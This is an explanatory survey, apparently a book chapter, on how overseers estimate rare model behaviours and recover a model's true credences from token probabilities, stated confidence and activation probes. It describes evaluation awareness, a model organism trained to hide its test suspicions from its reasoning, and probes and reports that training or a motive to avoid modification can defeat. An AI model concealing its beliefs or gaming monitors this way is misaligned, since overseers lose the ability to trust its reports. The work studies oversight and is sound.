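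Liu and colleagues' method generates many responses in parallel and needs no second model. At set points, it pauses and groups the responses by signs in the model's activations that the behaviour may be coming. It copies responses in promising groups and drops some in crowded ones, adjusting their weights so that each group keeps its total weight. Suppose 4 of 100 equally weighted responses look promising. The method might continue 50 copies of these, each with a weight of 0.04/50 = 0.0008, and 50 of the others, each with a weight of 0.96/50 = 0.0192. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the responses are grouped, but poor grouping makes it noisier.

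### How to score an estimate of one in a billion

Squared error is useless at this scale, since guessing zero for an event at one in a billion gives an error of 10⁻¹⁸. If r is the true probability and g the estimate, Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = r/g − ln(r/g) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio of r to g, so an estimate that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7 whether the true probability is one in a thousand or one in a billion. An estimate that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Yang and colleagues instead report how many powers of ten cover the error in 95% of repeated runs. After training, the smaller model averaged 1.2 for events rarer than one in ten million, with 128 samples per estimate. That is a factor of about 16, so the model might estimate the probability of a one in 100 million event as anywhere from one in 6 million to one in 1.6 billion.

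The Itakura–Saito loss is undefined when the estimate is zero, a common result for rare events. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an overseer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite:

loss = integral from r to g of (t − r) / (t + ε)^α dt

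The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at g = 0. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. The two penalties are roughly equal at α = 1.5, and the penalty for underestimates is larger when α is above that. With ε = 0, the loss becomes the Itakura–Saito loss at α = 2 and squared error at α = 0, apart from a constant factor.

Parulekar and Liu also built an estimator that reaches a rare event in stages. For example, if each of six stages has a one-in-ten chance given the stage before, the event has a one-in-a-million chance. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, the estimator beat the strongest earlier method on two of Wu and Hilton's three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the older method of recombining activations could do better because that method tends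 to overestimate. An overseer who fears missing a dangerous behaviour might therefore prefer the older method, even though it is less accurate.

All these comparisons need events whose true probability is known, and finding that probability takes a lot of computation for large models. An overseer can test an estimator on behaviours common enough to count, such as those that occur 1 in 10,000 times, and then apply it to rarer ones. The estimate for a one-in-a-billion behaviour would then depend on the assumption that the estimator's errors don't grow over the five powers of ten in between.

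## Can a conversion be trusted where outcomes are never observed?

An overseer needs labelled outcomes to fit a recalibration map, but some of the beliefs that overseers care about have none. For example, nobody can check a model's answer when someone asks whether it has experiences. An overseer who wants to measure whether a model thinks it is in a test does have labels, because they know which prompts come from tests. But a map fitted to those labels estimates how often prompts with a given reading are tests, rather than how strongly the model believes that they are.

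### One reading, two beliefs

Suppose a model's stated confidence that it is in a test is 75%. If its stated confidence matches its credence, its credence is also 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. If its stated log-odds are always half its actual log-odds, a stated 75% corresponds to a credence of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1.

Low readings are just as ambiguous. Suppose the model states a 2% chance that its plan will cause an accident. On a faithful scale its credence is 2%, but on the halved scale it is about 0.04%. An overseer who orders an inspection whenever the model's credence is above 0.1% would order one in the first case but not the second.

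More readings from the same channel can't settle the matter. Let c be the credence, f the channel and h any other increasing function from probabilities to probabilities. Then

f(c) = f(h⁻¹(h(c)))

so a credence of h(c), read through a channel that first undoes h, gives exactly the same number as a credence of c read through f.

Economists meet a similar problem when they infer beliefs from bets. Suppose a farmer will pay up to 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the crop fails. The farmer may think failure is as likely as not. Or the farmer may put the chance at 20% but value money four times as much after a failure, which fits the same price because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. Scoring rules, which reward people for accurate probabilities, don't remove the problem. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues explain in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* that these rules, as traditionally used, work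 only for someone who maximises expected value, and they show how to correct for other attitudes to risk. An overseer who infers a model's belief from its decisions likewise has to assume something about what the model values.

### Calibrating on known probabilities

An overseer can fit a conversion on questions with calculable answers, such as the dice questions suggested for testing rare-event beliefs, and then apply it to questions whose outcomes are never observed. Dixon's comparison with exact posteriors was a test of this kind, and several studies from 2026 show how well the approach can work.

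*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) used 92 problems with exact answers, presented in 365 versions, including tables, counts and prose. The main model was Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities instead of text. When Porcedda asked directly for the probability of a statement, Jev missed the exact value by 0.08 on average. When the question offered "True" and "False" as options, it missed by 0.24 and usually gave "True" too much probability. Porcedda fitted a curve to this distortion and inverted it, which halved the error to 0.12. The inverted curve converts a reading of 0.63 to 0.40.

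Each question format therefore needs its own map, just as each scoring context does. The curve and the improvement also come from the same 92 problems. Some of the prompts state the probability, so they test how well Jev passes on a number it was given rather than how it expresses its own belief.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models that had to form the probability from evidence. They showed each model 100 flips of a biased coin and read the token probability of "heads" for the next flip. If all biases are equally likely at the start, the right probability after h heads in t flips is (h + 1)/(t + 2). After 75 heads in 100 flips, that is 76/102, or 0.745. Smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

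The larger models may still have had the right belief about the coin. The prompt told them to predict the next flip, so they may have been choosing the more likely side, as in Wagner and Abend's coin example. The overshoot could therefore come from a distorted belief, or from following the prompt despite an accurate belief, and the overseer can't tell which from the true probability.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gave models a prompt describing eight invented classes of protein, their prior probabilities and how each class behaves in experiments, so the correct answer followed from Bayes' rule. Without written reasoning, the probability the models gave the true class fell more than 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian agent's. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on a harder version with no exact formula,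 but matched the ideal agent when it could run code.

As with the dice questions, success at calculating these answers is weak evidence about beliefs that the model can't calculate, such as its credence that it is being tested.

Probes raise a further difficulty because researchers set their scale in training. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Gemma-2 9B that recommend flights after seeing which ones a user chose. They trained probes to recover an ideal Bayesian assistant's exact belief about the user's preferences from the models' activations. The probes came closer to that belief for a model fine-tuned on the ideal assistant's recommendations than for one fine-tuned on the user's real choices (a KL divergence of 0.35 versus 0.45, where 0 is a perfect match).

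This shows that the activations contain information about the right belief, but it doesn't show how strongly the model holds that belief. If the model's own log-odds were half as large as they should be, training would give the probe larger weights to compensate. The models' decisions don't show how strongly they hold a belief either, because many different beliefs can lead to the same recommendation. A closer match between the decoded belief and the ideal one also didn't predict a closer match between the model's choice probabilities and the ideal ones.

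### What coherence can and can't detect

Coherence tests need neither outcomes nor known probabilities. They check whether a model's readings for related claims fit together.

The simplest test is whether the probabilities read for a claim and its negation sum to 1. Let x be the model's log-odds for the claim, and suppose the channel's reading is ax + b. The log-odds of the negation are −x, so its reading is −ax + b, and the two readings add up to 2b. If the two probabilities sum to 1, b must be 0, but a can be any number, so the test detects a bias towards "yes" or "no" but not compression towards 0.5. With a = 0.5, for example, a credence of 0.9 gives probabilities of 0.75 for the claim and 0.25 for its negation, which still sum to 1.

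Such biases can be large. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked whether each of three possible labels applied to each of 160 items, and also whether it did not apply. The two probabilities should sum to 1, but the sum was off by an average of 0.064 for Jev, 0.122 for the stated probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B, and 0.293 for its token probabilities. In 196 of the 480 pairs, Qwen's token probabilities favoured "no" to both questions.

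Asking about each of the three labels separately can also reveal compression. If a model's credence in each label is one third and the channel halves its log-odds, each reading is 0.41 and the three sum to 1.24. Jev's readings summed to 1.14 on average. A bias towards "yes" also raises the sum, so an overseer should run both tests. Even then, the argument assumes that the underlying credences sum to 1. Yamin and colleagues, in their comparison of stated beliefs with decisions, note that someone can truthfully hold beliefs that aren't fully consistent. A sum of 1.24 could therefore be an accurate reading of credences that don't sum to 1.

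Related questions should go into separate conversations, because a model that has its earlier answer of 30% in context can get 70% for the negation by subtraction. Filbry and colleagues looked for sets of stated probabilities that would let someone place bets against the model and win whatever happened. When they asked related forecasting questions in separate conversations, they found such sets in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

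### Does evidence move the readings far enough?

Showing the model new evidence can reveal the compression that the negation test misses. By Bayes' rule, the evidence should shift the log-odds by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so the reading from a channel that halves log-odds will shift by only half that amount.

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested this on base models with up to about 14 billion parameters. In one example, the model completes "My favourite author is" with either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, before and after reading that the speaker prefers "social observers". The researchers measured how much this evidence changed the log-odds between Austen and Shakespeare, and compared that with the change expected from the model's own token probabilities for the evidence given each author.

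Larger models followed the expected changes more closely, but every model's odds changed too little. The reported slopes run from about 0.30 to 0.48. For Llama 3.1 8B the slope was 0.457, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplied them by about 2.9.

Noise in the expected changes would flatten the line, but it can't explain the whole shortfall. The correlation for this model was 0.739, so even if all the scatter came from that noise, the corrected slope would be 0.457/0.739², or 0.84, which is still below 1. The remaining gap could mean that the model updates too little, or that it updates correctly but token probabilities compress its beliefs. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not match the beliefs that guide a model's actions.

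Their test would also miss any compression that affects the evidence and the authors equally, because the expected and actual changes would shrink together. To measure compression, an overseer should use evidence of known strength. For example, if an urn is equally likely to be 80% red or 20% red, drawing one red ball should raise the log-odds that it is 80% red by ln 4, or about 1.39.

Another check is to ask the model the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Those answers give it no new evidence, so its probabilities shouldn't drift on average. When Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B in *From Drift to Coherence*, its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The early readings were therefore unstable, but the later ones may be no closer to what the model believes.

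### Why coherent reports can be false

Suppose a model has 90% credence that it is being tested, or log-odds of 2.2. The table shows the results of the negation and evidence tests for three distortions.

| What the channel does to the log-odds | Claim and negation | Evidence of known strength |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to every "yes" | Sum to more than 1 | Moves the reading by the right amount |
| Halves them all | Sum to 1 | Moves the reading half as far as it should |
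| Subtracts 4.4 for "I am in a test" and adds 4.4 for "I am not in a test" | Sum to 1 | Moves the reading by the right amount |

The last distortion turns 90% into 10% and passes both tests. If the model adjusts its answers to all related questions in the same way, its reports describe a complete and coherent set of beliefs that it doesn't hold. Coherence tests can't catch this, because they only compare reports with each other.

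A model's belief can also change unnoticed while its answers stay consistent. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes this in twenty questions, a game in which the model secretly picks an object and answers yes or no while the user tries to guess it. The model may switch to a different object without ever contradicting its earlier answers.

### From ordinary questions to the model's own situation

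A probe's calibration may not transfer even between ordinary datasets. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the same probes were much worse calibrated on a mental health dataset than on some others. The model's beliefs about itself are further from the training questions, and there are no known answers to check the probe against.

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, tried to make the training questions more like the ones whose answers can't be checked. They trained probes on questions with known answers about humans, language models in general and the model itself, such as whether humans can get bruises. In some training prompts, they ordered the model to answer "Yes" or "No" regardless of the truth, so that the probes could learn to distinguish the right answer from the model's output.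 They then applied the probes to about 50 questions on whether the model is sentient, meaning that it has conscious experiences that can feel good or bad.

On questions about itself, Qwen3-32B gave "Yes" an average token probability of 0.12, and a logistic regression probe gave 0.07. Two other types of probe agreed less well. When Kaiser and Enderby ordered the model to say "Yes", the estimate from one of them rose from about 0.15 to 0.79 along with the output, while the logistic regression probe's stayed below 0.25. The logistic regression probe was also the most accurate on held-out questions with known answers, so they trusted it over the others. This assumes that the best probe on checkable questions is also the best on questions about sentience.

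They tested this assumption on a case closer to the target. Models sometimes deny having knowledge that they almost certainly have, such as how people commit fraud. The probes were trained on similar questions about drugs and violent crime, but not about fraud or hacking. Where Qwen denied such knowledge, the logistic regression probe still gave "Yes" a probability close to 1. The probe therefore generalized to a new subject on which training may have pushed the model to answer falsely.

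This supports the direction of the probe's reading but not its size, which depends partly on the penalty on the weights. The 0.07 is therefore evidence that the model doesn't believe it is sentient, but not that its credence is 7%. Kaiser and Enderby also judge their probes by four conditions for calling a representation a belief. The representation should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, consistent under rewording, usable across subjects, and involved in producing the model's output. A probe could meet all four conditions and still exaggerate the log-odds by a factor of two.

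### Does the model think it is in a test?

If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it will behave with real users. Researchers therefore want to know when a model suspects it is being tested. They can ask it, look for remarks in its written reasoning, or train a probe, but these methods often give different answers.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite results from the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%. But the share in which the model mentioned an evaluation unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An overseer who relied on unprompted remarks would conclude that the newer model was less suspicious. The answers given afterwards don't prove that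 it was more suspicious, because the question itself may have prompted the suspicion.

Probe scores also correlate only weakly with models' remarks about being evaluated when compared prompt by prompt. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from the difference in activations between prompts that announce a real user and prompts that announce an AI evaluator. In each of six open models, the probe at the best layer separated benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7. Another model rated, from 0 to 3, how clearly each response to 1,000 benchmark questions showed awareness of an evaluation. The rank correlation between this rating and the probe's score was at most 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions.

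The correlation is low partly because the models seldom mention a test. In the model that mentioned one most often, only about 6% of responses scored above 0. Even a probe that ranked all of those responses above the rest would have a rank correlation of about √(3 × 0.06 × 0.94), or 0.41. Steering four of the models along the probe's direction made them mention evaluation more, so the direction affects what they write. But this doesn't show that the probe's score reliably indicates what a model thinks about a particular prompt.

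Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing label. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. Then they tested whether other methods could predict the symbol from activations before it appeared. They built these methods on the model as it was before this training, so none could succeed just by detecting the trained behaviour.

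| Method | Best median AUROC over four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.66 |
| Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words | 0.72 |
| Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations | 0.63 |

Even these figures overstate how well the methods work, because they come from the best of many variants. The best probe reached 0.79 on real chats but only 0.51 on a benchmark designed to study evaluation awareness. A probe based on contrasting prompts like those of Heidari and colleagues did no better than chance on the real chats. A probe can therefore tell test datasets from ordinary conversations without showing which prompts the model itself believes are tests.

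The symbol is also an imperfect label. It appeared mostly on prompts that looked like exam questions. The model used it in 99.7% of responses on MMLU but only 5% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The original model had often suspected that harmful requests were tests, and the symbol doesn't track those suspicions. Some of the methods' apparent errors could therefore be correct detections of suspicions that the symbol didn't mark.

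An overseer could create a known probability for something close to this belief by announcing that 30% of the conversations in a batch are tests and choosing them at random. A model that believed the announcement and saw no other clues should give a 30% probability to any one conversation being a test. But the overseer would need to word the announcement carefully. When Donnelly and colleagues told the model that an interaction was not an evaluation, it used the symbol in 0.1% of its MMLU responses, compared with 98.3% when they told it that it was in deployment. The model may also repeat the announced 30% whatever it believes.

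### When training or a motive breaks the map

A conversion fitted to a reading depends on the link between the reading and the model's belief staying the same. Training the model to produce a particular reading can break that link, because the training rewards any change that produces that reading. The model's belief may change, or the belief may stay the same and no longer show up in the reading.

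Suppose a model believes it is in a test on half of all prompts. A probe fires on 90% of those prompts and on 10% of the others, so when the probe doesn't fire, there is a 10% chance that the model believes it is in a test. Developers then train the model to keep the probe from firing, and the two rates fall to 9% and 1%. The model still believes it is in a test on half of all prompts, and when the probe fires, the chance that it believes so is still 90%. But when the probe doesn't fire, the chance is now 0.91/(0.91 + 0.99), or 48%, and an overseer using the old conversion would still put it at 10%.

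The same thing can happen to any channel. Donnelly and colleagues' training cut how often the model's reasoning on MMLU mentioned test questions from 34.5% to 17.0%, while the symbol showed that the model still recognised almost all of them. Kim and colleagues trained for coherence by fine-tuning models to stop their probabilities drifting between repeated answers. This makes the readings more stable, but the stability is then no longer independent evidence that the model has a settled belief.

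A motive to misreport can make a conversion inaccurate even if the model was never trained against the reading. A model may have no reason to misstate its confidence on trivia but have one to understate its belief that it is being tested, for example if admitting the suspicion leads developers to change it. A conversion fitted on trivia would be based on data with no examples of this. Scoring rules such as the Brier score don't help much either, since they reward honest confidence only on questions whose answers someone can check.

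An overseer can reduce these risks by not using at least one channel to train the model or to choose which version to release. Choosing the version that triggers the probe least favours models that hide the signal, much as training does. After every round of training, the overseer should repeat the tests with known probabilities and look for cases like the fraud questions, where the model has a reason to give an answer the overseer knows is false.

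As with rare events, an overseer should report a range instead of a single number. If the overseer thinks the model states its confidence by multiplying the log-odds of its credence by somewhere between 0.5 and 1, a stated 75% converts to a credence between 75% and 90%. This range accounts only for compression, and the model's credence could be anywhere if it is deliberately misreporting.
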